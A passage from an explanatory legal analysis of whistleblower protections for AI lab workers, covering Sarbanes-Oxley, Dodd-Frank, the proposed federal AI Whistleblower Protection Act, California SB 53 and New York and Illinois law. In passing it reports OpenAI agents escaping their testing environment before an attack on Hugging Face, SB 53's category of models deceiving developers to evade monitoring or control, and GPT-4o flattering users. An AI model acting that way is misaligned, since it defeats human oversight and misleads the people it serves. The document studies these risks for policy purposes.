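How much a law protects workers can also depend on who runs the agency responsible for it. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned financial companies that broad confidentiality agreements could violate their industry's whistleblower provision, section 1057 of the Consumer Financial Protection Act, but it later withdrew the warning. congress.wiki's *Senate Floor* (2026) records that Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, moved in May to take up a resolution against the withdrawal.

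The existing law that comes closest to covering AI safety is probably 41 U.S.C. 4712, which applies to federal contractors. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a law. A similar statute covers defence contractors. An AI lab that sells its models to the government could therefore already owe its staff some protection. But a court might require a connection between the danger and the contract, and neither statute covers a lab without a federal contract or grant.

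### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

For most AI workers, the more obvious federal options are two laws about fraud. One is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 806 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. They can report to a manager, a federal agency or Congress.

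The burden of proof favours the worker, who has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that she doesn't have to prove that the company meant to retaliate. Her report can be one of several reasons for the dismissal, which matters when a company blames a reorganisation.

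Section 806 covers Google, Microsoft and Meta, which are publicly traded. It doesn't cover the staff of most private AI labs, though some labs may come under it by going public. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October for a stock market flotation, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The protection generally begins later, when the registration takes effect and the company has to file regular reports with the SEC.

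The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rewards for people who report to the SEC and a separate ban on retaliation. The ban also applies to private companies, which can defraud investors when they sell shares. In 2018, for example, the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with misleading investors.

However, Dodd-Frank protects a worker only if she reports to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the data-centre company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. The company fired him before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that he wasn't a whistleblower under Dodd-Frank, because the act defines one as somebody who has reported to the SEC. Under the SEC's current rules, the report must be in writing and come before the retaliation.

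The ruling penalises workers who report problems internally first, as most companies ask them to. If an engineer at a private lab raises a problem with her manager and is fired before she writes to the SEC, she has no Dodd-Frank protection. Somers, unlike her, worked for a listed company and could have used Sarbanes-Oxley.

### Safety complaints as fraud complaints

Because the available laws are about fraud, lawyers often present a safety problem as a lie to investors. In 2021, lawyers for Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had copied thousands of pages of internal documents, filed at least eight such complaints with the SEC. They compared the company's public statements about matters such as hate speech and teenagers' mental health with internal research that seemed to contradict them. The lawyers accused Facebook of misleading investors about the harm, since causing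 it might have been lawful.

Haugen's documents led to Senate hearings and years of public argument about social media. As far as is publicly known, the SEC hasn't brought an enforcement case based on her complaints. She had already left Facebook, so she didn't need protection from dismissal. She also gave documents to The Wall Street Journal, and federal securities law wouldn't have protected her from retaliation for that. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't protect disclosures to the press. Boeing had dismissed two auditors who had talked to a Seattle newspaper.

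Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, used the same theory when he sued its owner, Meta, for retaliation under Sarbanes-Oxley in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data, that this breached a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, and that Meta was hiding the problem from its shareholders. He said he had warned senior executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, and had gone to the SEC and the Labor Department before Meta dismissed him in February 2025. Meta said it had dismissed him for poor performance and that the Labor Department had rejected his complaint. Poor security alone isn't enough for a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, so a security engineer also has to connect it to fraud or a breach of SEC rules.

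This approach is particularly weak at AI companies because some already tell investors that their products are dangerous. According to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic warned in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A researcher who thinks Anthropic's next model is dangerous would struggle to argue that the company had hidden the general risk from shareholders.

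She would have a stronger case if the company had made a specific false statement, such as that it finishes every promised test before a launch. A general warning doesn't necessarily excuse a company that already knows of a specific problem. In a 2021 case about a security flaw at Google, the same federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over filings that had allegedly presented a risk as hypothetical after it had materialised. But if a lab has told investors nothing false or misleading, a worker can't turn her safety complaint into a securities complaint, however serious the danger.

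### What the AI bill would protect

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would protect AI workers' reports about an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". Workers could report a danger without having to describe it as fraud.

The proposed Act defines an AI security vulnerability as a failure or lapse in security that could let someone acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology" by theft or other means. The technology must be at least comparable to the state of the art at the time. An engineer could report that her lab had poorly protected its newest model's files against foreign spies, but the definition wouldn't cover similar carelessness with a model that rivals had long surpassed. The definition also fits the July attack on Hugging Face badly, because it requires that a person could acquire the technology. OpenAI's agents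 escaped their testing environment, and they could do damage without anyone acquiring the model.

A worker who had seen the agents escaping would probably have relied on the definition of an AI violation, which has two parts. The first covers breaches of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. Breaking into another company's computers could qualify, but a breach of California law alone would not. The second covers any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. A company can commit this second kind of violation without breaking any other law.

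The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs, and employers of any size. It would cover a junior engineer who finds a problem outside her own work. But the employer must be someone who pays the worker for her work, which could leave outside evaluators partly unprotected. A researcher at METR, which examined the Hugging Face attack, could bring a claim against METR if it dismissed her for reporting OpenAI to Congress. The bill would do little for her if OpenAI responded by ending METR's access to its models, because OpenAI isn't her employer.

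The bill defines artificial intelligence very broadly. The definition includes any system that can learn from experience and improve with data, as well as techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". The bill excludes ordinary commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, but only from one of the terms it uses to define AI. An engineer who works on an AI assistant inside an office program might therefore have to argue that the bill covers her.

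A worker could take her information to the federal attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or a congressional committee. The wording doesn't limit the agencies to federal ones, so California's attorney general arguably counts. She could also tell her supervisor, or a colleague she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or act. Protecting these internal reports would avoid the problem Somers had. The bill would also protect workers who testify or help with an investigation.

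An AI tester needs only a reasonable belief that what she reports is a vulnerability or violation. Courts usually read this kind of standard to require that she sincerely believes it and that someone with her training and information could reasonably agree. Because of her expertise, a judge would take her doubts about a biological test seriously, but might also expect her to notice an obvious error in her data that an office assistant would miss.

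### Complaints, courts and remedies

The bill borrows its procedure mostly from aviation law and its double back pay from Dodd-Frank.

| Law | Reports it protects | Who must receive the report | First step after retaliation | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Fraud or breaches of SEC rules at listed companies | A manager, a federal agency or Congress | Labor Department complaint within 180 days | Reinstatement, back pay, legal costs |
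| Dodd-Frank | Breaches of securities law | The SEC | Federal lawsuit, generally within three years of learning the relevant facts | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal costs |
| S. 1792 (not law) | AI security vulnerabilities and AI violations | A manager, an agency or Congress | Labor Department complaint, apparently within 90 days | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensatory damages, legal costs |

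Under the bill, a worker would first have to complain to the Labor Department within 90 days, the limit in the aviation rules that the bill applies to these complaints. If the department didn't issue a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as offering six years to file a claim, but that limit applies to lawsuits. Even for a lawsuit, she would usually have only three years from when she learned the relevant facts, or should have learned them.

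The aviation rules would give a whistleblower the same favourable burden of proof as Sarbanes-Oxley. If a company dismissed a worker a week after her report, a negative performance review written afterwards would be weak evidence for the company's defence.

Suppose the lab pays her $300,000 a year, and she wins her case after two years without work. The bill would entitle her to $1.2 million in double back pay, before interest. In that time, $1 million of the equity grant described earlier would also have vested. The bill doesn't mention equity, so a court would have to decide whether it counts as back pay, which the bill doubles, or as an ordinary loss, which it doesn't. If she had found an equally well-paid job within a month, her back pay would be very small, because courts normally subtract what a worker earns elsewhere.

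Getting her old job back might also appeal to her less than to a factory worker, since her managers would control her projects and could restrict her access to unreleased models. The bill bans discrimination in the terms of her employment, but she would have to bring another complaint to enforce this. The bill also doesn't offer a reward for reporting, and only workers who suffer retaliation can receive the double back pay.

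No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and an employer couldn't require a worker to go through private arbitration before using them. Sarbanes-Oxley also bars forced arbitration, but federal appeals courts have allowed it for Dodd-Frank retaliation claims. This matters because a public trial may reveal how the company made the decision the worker objected to. Unlike the SEC's rule against obstructing reports, the bill doesn't let an agency fine a company merely for having employees sign an intimidating agreement. A worker who reads such an agreement and stays quiet hasn't suffered retaliation, so she would have no grounds for a complaint.

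### Lawful dangers, journalists and refusals

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" also appears in the law that protects federal civil servants. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), an appeals court told the board that hears civil servants' cases to consider how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A court could treat the AI bill differently, but it would probably start with these three factors.

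Under this test, a danger that breaks no law can qualify if the worker can describe it concretely. A tester whose early results show that a model gives a novice accurate instructions for a dangerous step has a good case, especially if the launch is next week. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade concerns the worst possible harm, but it doesn't identify a particular model, failure or date. The bill would be much less likely to protect such a report, even from an expert. The company must also have failed to respond appropriately to the danger, so it could argue that an extra safeguard or a smaller release was an appropriate response.

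The bill would still help with many ordinary disputes. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times article of 29 September reporting that OpenAI staff had warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, and that executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying launches. Federal law currently gives little protection to such warnings inside a private company unless they concern fraud, a government contract or another subject that Congress has chosen. Under S. 1792, a warning to a supervisor would be protected if the employee reasonably believed that the weak oversight created a specific danger.

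The bill doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, the public, outside researchers or nonprofits, so it wouldn't have settled whether OpenAI could dismiss three researchers in October over contacts with outsiders such as Ryan Greenblatt. Mikita Balesni's proposal that companies shouldn't hide their models' reasoning went to a senior executive. The executive might count as a permitted recipient, but a proposal about future designs isn't obviously a report of a specific danger.

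The bill also does not mention refusing work, although the consumer finance whistleblower law protects employees who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe is illegal. S. 1792 would protect an engineer for telling her manager that a launch was dangerous, but not for then declining to approve it. If the lab dismissed her, it would say the reason was that she had not done her job, and it could win if it proved that it would have dismissed her even without the warning.

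### The bill's progress in Congress

Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. According to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage current and former employees from talking to the government, including Congress. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the bill's referral to the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee the day it was introduced, and no further action by June 2026.

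The 22 groups that backed the bill wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican. The Senate Judiciary Committee quotes their argument that earlier technology whistleblowers had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". This is a better reason for the bill than abusive contracts. The SEC could already punish some of those contracts, but existing federal laws usually don't cover reports of lawful dangers.

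In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500. This procedure avoids a committee vote and a long debate, but a single senator can block it by objecting. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that senators from both parties blocked bills, including the Kids Online Safety Act, this way in the last week before the election recess. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators stopped attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Legal 500 doesn't name an objector to Grassley's bill or give a reason, so the failed attempt is weak evidence of how many senators oppose it. On 5 November Legal 500 described the bill as still pending.

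If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, including 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Grassley will therefore lose his committee chairmanship, but the Democrats who helped introduce his bill will be in the majority. President Trump could still veto the bill.

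### Federal bills that could override state protections

Two other federal proposals would regulate frontier developers directly and could weaken the protections states already offer those developers' employees. The Frontier Act came out of a larger draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. It would require frontier developers to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would require registered evaluators to assess models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. None of these duties protects an employee's job, so an engineer who noticed a danger before an evaluator did would still need a whistleblower law.

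Preemption, by which a federal law overrides state law, threatens state protections. Anthropic's draft would preempt California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which contains the state's special protections for AI whistleblowers. For three years, or longer if Congress extended the period, the larger Obernolte-Trahan draft would override state laws on how developers build AI models. Saxena cites Trahan's office as saying that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would move to the federal level.

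Whether SB 53's whistleblower rules would survive a federal preemption law depends on that law's wording. Defenders of the rules could argue that a ban on retaliation regulates employment rather than how models are built. A developer could answer that the rules apply only to AI risks and are part of the state law that Congress meant to replace. General state whistleblower laws are more likely to survive because they cover every industry.

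Preemption could also harm workers indirectly. If no state law requires a lab to follow its published safety framework, an engineer who reports a skipped test is reporting only a broken promise, and even a surviving general whistleblower law may no longer protect her. A federal duty to follow the framework would solve this, and breaching that duty would count as an AI violation under S. 1792. The two kinds of federal bill would therefore work best together. Preemption without whistleblower protection could leave AI workers in California worse off than they are now.

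Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the preemption language in its proposal. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was reworking the Frontier Act in November so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, but Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. That version would be much less likely to threaten strong state whistleblower rules. S. 1792 doesn't mention state law, and a court would have little reason to read it as removing state protections that help the same workers.

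### Whether AI needs its own statute

A special law for AI workers would add to the existing patchwork of protections. A chemist who reports a lawful but deadly danger at a private laboratory may be as exposed to retaliation as an AI tester, and it is hard to explain why federal law should protect only one of them. A general law covering anyone who reports a substantial and specific danger would be fairer. But passing one would mean persuading nearly every industry at once, and Congress has protected workers one industry at a time because that is easier. Congress could still extend protection to workers like the chemist after passing an AI law.

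The bill's breadth is a more serious problem. Its definition of AI could cover a shop that uses software to forecast sales, and employers cannot be sure what counts as an "appropriate" response to a danger. Congress could limit the second kind of AI violation to companies that develop or sell powerful models without making the bill much less useful. Even without this change, the requirement of a specific danger would remove many trivial claims, since poor sales forecasts rarely threaten public safety.

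The bill covers reports only to managers and government bodies and protects only lawful acts, which should ease companies' concerns about their secrets. An employer could still dismiss an employee who filed a report only to protect her job, if it proved that it would have dismissed her without the report.

The Labor Department's limited expertise in AI is a harder problem. Its investigators would have to decide whether a tester reasonably believed that a model was dangerous, though not whether she was right, using evidence that AI researchers themselves dispute. They already handle complaints about nuclear reactors and aircraft, but they can compare those complaints with detailed safety rules, and AI has far fewer such rules.

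### The engineer in San Francisco

In the skipped-test example, the engineer's lab is private, so Sarbanes-Oxley's main protection doesn't cover her. Dodd-Frank could protect her if the lab told investors that it finishes every promised test before a launch and she reports that false statement to the SEC in writing before the lab retaliates. She has already objected to her manager, so she has a reason to write quickly. If the lab has a federal contract, the contractor law may also protect her. If the lab falsely told the government that the test was complete to get paid, the False Claims Act could protect her. If none of this is true, federal whistleblower law probably leaves the lab free to dismiss her for objecting.

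S. 1792 would protect her objection to her manager, and a later report to Congress or a government agency, if she reasonably believed that the launch ignored a substantial and specific danger. An unfinished test alone doesn't show such a danger, because the finished test might have found nothing. Her position would be much stronger if the early results were worrying, if a previous model had come close to the lab's own limit, or if the lab had no other safeguard against biological misuse. She would do well to include any such facts in her objection, as well as the delay.

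Neither the fraud laws nor the bill would protect her if she told a journalist or simply refused to sign the release. Her colleague in London probably couldn't rely on S. 1792, because American courts presume that federal laws don't apply abroad unless Congress clearly says so, and the bill doesn't.

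## State laws for frontier AI developers

California has a law of the kind that Congress hasn't passed. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It added a chapter to the Business and Professions Code that requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It also added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code, which protect some of the developers' employees when they report a danger or a breach of the new duties.

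Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is classed as large, and has extra duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list is probably longer now, because training runs have grown.

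### Who is covered and what they can report

The new protections apply to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) that causes injury or loss of property, a loss of control that injures someone, and any harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

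An engineer who tests whether models can help make biological weapons clearly fits this definition. Other jobs are harder to place, and a court may have to decide which ones count. LawAI points out that a broad reading would include everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading would include only the safety team, or only the part of it that deals with catastrophic risks.

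A covered employee may report that the developer has breached its duties under SB 53. She may also report a danger that breaks no law, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion. The model must also do at least one of the following:

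- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and from information that is already publicly available in much the same form.

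The danger must also be "specific and substantial", a phrase SB 53 doesn't define. Grassley's federal bill uses the same adjectives, so a California court might also ask how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. An employee reporting either a danger or a breach needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals it.

### Why breaking a safety framework is reportable

The most useful rule for the engineer in the skipped-test example is in the Business and Professions Code, which requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, assesses its models against them, applies safeguards and reviews the results before a launch. A developer that skips a test it promised in its framework therefore breaks state law, and an employee can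 report this without showing that anybody was in danger.

Employees can also report breaches of a developer's other duties. With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. LawAI considers this the first law to protect employees who correct their company's claims about its safety framework, though only if they do so by telling the authorities.

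Only the attorney general can sue over these breaches, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Launching without the test would still be far cheaper than waiting in the earlier example, where a two-week delay costs a lab $50 million. The duty to comply with the framework may therefore help engineers who report breaches more than it helps prevent them.

The rule's main weakness is that the developer writes the framework. If a lab promises only "appropriate" testing rather than a named test before every launch, its employees have very little that is definite to report. SB 53 gives developers up to 30 days to publish a change, the same period OpenAI allows itself, so a lab that dropped its promise of a named test the day before launch would argue that it had broken nothing.

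### Reporting channels and contracts

SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Luskin (2025) questioned in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. LawAI has the same doubt, so an engineer would be safer writing to a federal agency than to her senator.

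An employee can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), officials must keep the caller's and the employer's identities confidential during their initial review. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. But the attorney general may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

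A frontier developer may not adopt or enforce a policy, or enter into a contract, that prevents covered employees from making these reports. Signing such a contract breaks the law even if the developer never enforces it, which addresses a gap in the federal bill. The ban doesn't cover a clause that only forbids talking to journalists.

Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights. They can display a notice in the workplace and give an equivalent one to new and remote staff, or send everyone a written notice each year and have them acknowledge it. An employee who received a personal notice could use it as evidence that they were covered, because the company would find it awkward to argue otherwise.

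Large frontier developers must provide a "reasonable" internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. An objection that a manager rejected should therefore still reach the directors, but perhaps not for three months, by which time the model may already be on sale.

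LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't define what makes the reporting process reasonable, so a company could put its own lawyers in charge of it. The law also doesn't forbid a company from trying to identify the person who made a report.

### If the company retaliates

A covered employee can sue over retaliation, but National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private citizens can't sue over a developer's other breaches of the act. The burden of proof is essentially the same as in Sarbanes-Oxley. Once the employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

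She can also ask a court for a temporary injunction while her case continues. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether refusing the injunction would frighten other covered employees. An appeal doesn't suspend the injunction. If it put her back in her job, her shares could continue to vest, and if she were on a visa, she might not need a new sponsor. An early injunction could then be worth more to her than compensation two years later. The company could still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

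If a worker wins, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees. Luskin criticised SB 53 for not mentioning back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, and for allowing companies to require private arbitration. But its remedies add to those in other California laws, so a dismissed worker would normally bring several claims together. One is for wrongful dismissal against public policy, a claim created by California's courts that can lead to damages. SB 53 doesn't set a deadline for suing, so California's general three-year limit for claims based on a statute probably applies, compared with 90 days in Grassley's bill.

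California can do little to punish a company for retaliation. LawAI puts the Labor Commissioner's maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as a large frontier developer. A company has much more reason to fear a lawsuit from the employee.

### What California's general statute adds

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry. Subsection (a), reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, forbids policies that prevent employees from reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a state or federal statute or a local, state or federal regulation. Subsection (b) forbids retaliation for such a report. Employees can report to any government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.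 They can also testify to a public body holding an inquiry.

SB 53's duties are state law, so any employee of a frontier developer can report a breach under section 1102.5, even if her job has nothing to do with safety. SB 53 expressly preserves this right. LawAI thinks such an employee could probably also use the anonymous channel to report a breach, but a company might limit access to covered employees.

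The general statute also protects safety staff in ways that SB 53 doesn't explicitly state. It applies even when reporting the problem is part of the employee's job. Without this rule, a company might argue that a tester who reported an unfinished test was only doing her normal work. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a report can count as a disclosure even if the recipient already knew about the violation. This ruling could matter a lot to the engineer, whose manager already knows that the test is unfinished. According to CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections*, the statute also forbids punishing an employee because the employer thinks she may make a report.

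But section 1102.5 generally doesn't protect reports of dangers that break no law. The exception is reports of conditions that are unsafe for employees themselves, according to *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice from California State University, Dominguez Hills. An employee not covered by SB 53 therefore has little statutory protection if she warns of a lawful danger to the public.

### Criticisms of SB 53

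Earlier drafts of the bill protected more people. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered in April 2025 covered every employee, and a later California Legislature analysis described protections for "employees and contractors". San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* traced the final narrowing to amendments between 2 and 5 September. An expert panel convened by Governor Newsom had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told the newspaper soon after the bill passed that he couldn't recall the details of the late changes.

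Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower coverage. He said that if too many people had protection, more might use it unfairly, and that the labs had reasonable concerns about trade secrets. That argument is weak for SB 53, because the law protects only reports to managers and the government. LawAI makes the better argument that people who work on these risks are likely to make better-informed reports. Still, an engineer who maintains the testing computers might notice escaped AI agents before the safety team does. She could report any breach of law, but reporting a danger that broke no law would be risky for her.

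Leaving out contractors is harder to defend. The San Francisco Public Press reports that they often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and LawAI notes that companies often use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Some may legally be employees despite their job title, because California generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. But if a red-teamer relied on this presumption, a court would have to find that she was an employee before it considered her report.

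LawAI observes that under the threshold of 50 people, a foreseeable risk of 49 deaths isn't a catastrophic risk, and neither is a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. New York's whistleblower law has no such minimum. California's legislators did lower the threshold from the April 2025 draft, which required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The definition also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs, however large it is.

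Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a danger from a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, and she needs only reasonable cause, not proof. Tracy Rosenberg of the group Oakland Privacy therefore overstated the problem when she said that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The San Francisco Public Press stated in a comparison with other laws that SB 53 gives no protection before harm occurs, but the text doesn't support this. Most critical safety incidents do require actual harm, but the law uses them to determine which employees are covered, based on their jobs.

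The definition still leaves out a lot. OpenAI's testers could not have used it to report their unease about GPT-4o, because it doesn't list flattering users. An engineer who saw OpenAI's agents escaping before the attack on Hugging Face would have come closer to meeting the definition, because the agents were evading the company's control, but she would also have needed reason to foresee more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. If the escape breached OpenAI's published framework, she could have reported the breach much more easily. The exclusion for lawful federal activity may also leave staff on military projects without protection. Luskin compared this with the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful and harmed people's health.

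SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to the press, even when the danger is imminent, and confidential reports are useful only if the recipient can act on them. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its plans. An engineer who reported a danger that broke no law might keep her job and see the model launch anyway. In *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, Varona (2026) reported that California's recommendations for AI safety legislation, published on 18 November 2026, include ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

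SB 53 also requires reasonable cause for protection from retaliation, whether an employee reports inside or outside the company, although it seems at first to set a stricter standard for outside reports. Employees need only good faith to use the anonymous channel. An honest employee with thin evidence may therefore use the channel properly but have no claim under SB 53 if the company works out who she is and dismisses her. The legislature could fix this by protecting everyone who uses the channel in good faith.

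### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report incidents, and will let the state's attorney general sue those that don't comply, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. The San Francisco Public Press reported that New York would rely on its existing law to protect whistleblowers.

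That law, section 740 of the state's Labor Law, is broader than California's in several ways. It covers former employees and individual contractors, and it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" without requiring a minimum number of casualties. However, workers usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as an imminent and serious danger. The RAISE Act will help whistleblowers mainly by creating new legal duties whose breach they can report.

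Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315, but workers there can rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act instead. Since January 2025, that act has protected employees who believe in good faith that their employer is breaking the law or creating a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

| Law | Who is protected | Dangers that break no law | Who can receive the report |
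|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Only if they result from a catastrophic risk | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues with authority to act |
| California section 1102.5 | All employees | Only unsafe conditions for employees | Government agencies, managers, colleagues with authority to act |
| New York section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Yes, if substantial and specific | Supervisors and public bodies |
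| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Yes, if substantial and specific | Managers, directors and government agencies |

None of these laws has a general rule protecting workers who go to a journalist. Mondaq reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, issued an alert inviting people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints with her office through a secure portal.

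### SB 53's first year

No retaliation lawsuit or official report under SB 53's whistleblower rules appears to have become public in the law's first year. The attorney general must publish anonymised figures on covered employees' reports every year from 1 January 2027. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has reported anything, because the reports are confidential, arbitration is private and lawsuits often take months to prepare.

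California's lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't show much about how SB 53 is working either. The caption of the Attorney General's complaint cites the state's unfair competition law but not SB 53, though the state can use the unfair competition law to sue over breaches of other statutes.

The California attorney general's office said that OpenAI hadn't answered its detailed questions about similar incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the office invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. Section 1102.5 would protect an OpenAI employee in California who did so if she had reasonable cause to believe that her information revealed a breach of law. SB 53 would probably have helped the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October less, because its list of recipients doesn't include outside researchers and evaluators.

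### The engineer in San Francisco under California law

In the skipped-test example, the lab is a large frontier developer if its models exceed the computing threshold. The engineer is a covered employee if her job includes assessing biological risks, as her role in approving the release suggests. The lab must comply with its published framework, which commits it to running the test. Her objection to her manager already counts as a report to someone with authority over her, and she could report to the attorney general next.

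Before the launch, the lab's best defence may be that it hasn't yet broken its promise, since SB 53 refers to a developer that "has violated" its duties. That defence would no longer work after the launch. Before then, the engineer could reply that her report also concerned a danger, but only if the early results or other facts showed a specific one. If the lab had already falsely claimed that the test was complete, that claim could itself be a breach. Section 1102.5 might also help her if the lab dismissed her because it expected her to report the launch.

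She should therefore put her objection in writing, quote the promise in the framework, and include any worrying results. If the lab dismisses her, she can seek an injunction and make the lab prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. Her report may not stop the launch, though. The attorney general could ask a court to intervene under the unfair competition law, but a few days would be very little time to do it.

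If she worked in sales, she probably wouldn't be a covered employee. Section 1102.5 would still protect her if she reported the broken promise to her manager or to a government agency. She would need a reasonable basis for her belief, so having seen the launch schedule and test records would help her more than having heard a rumour from a colleague. If the framework had never promised the test, she would have very little protection for warning that the launch was dangerous.

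If she were a contractor, neither California law would protect her unless she could show that she was legally an employee. The federal trade secrets law would still let her send the evidence to the attorney general in confidence, but the lab could end her contract. A contractor doing the same work in New York would have a much better claim.

Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 would protect an employee's disclosure to a journalist, even if every word were true and the lab had broken the law. If she had gone to the attorney general first, the lab couldn't punish her for that report, but it could say that it dismissed her for talking to the journalist. It would win if it proved this by clear and convincing evidence.

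## Whistleblower law in Britain and the European Union

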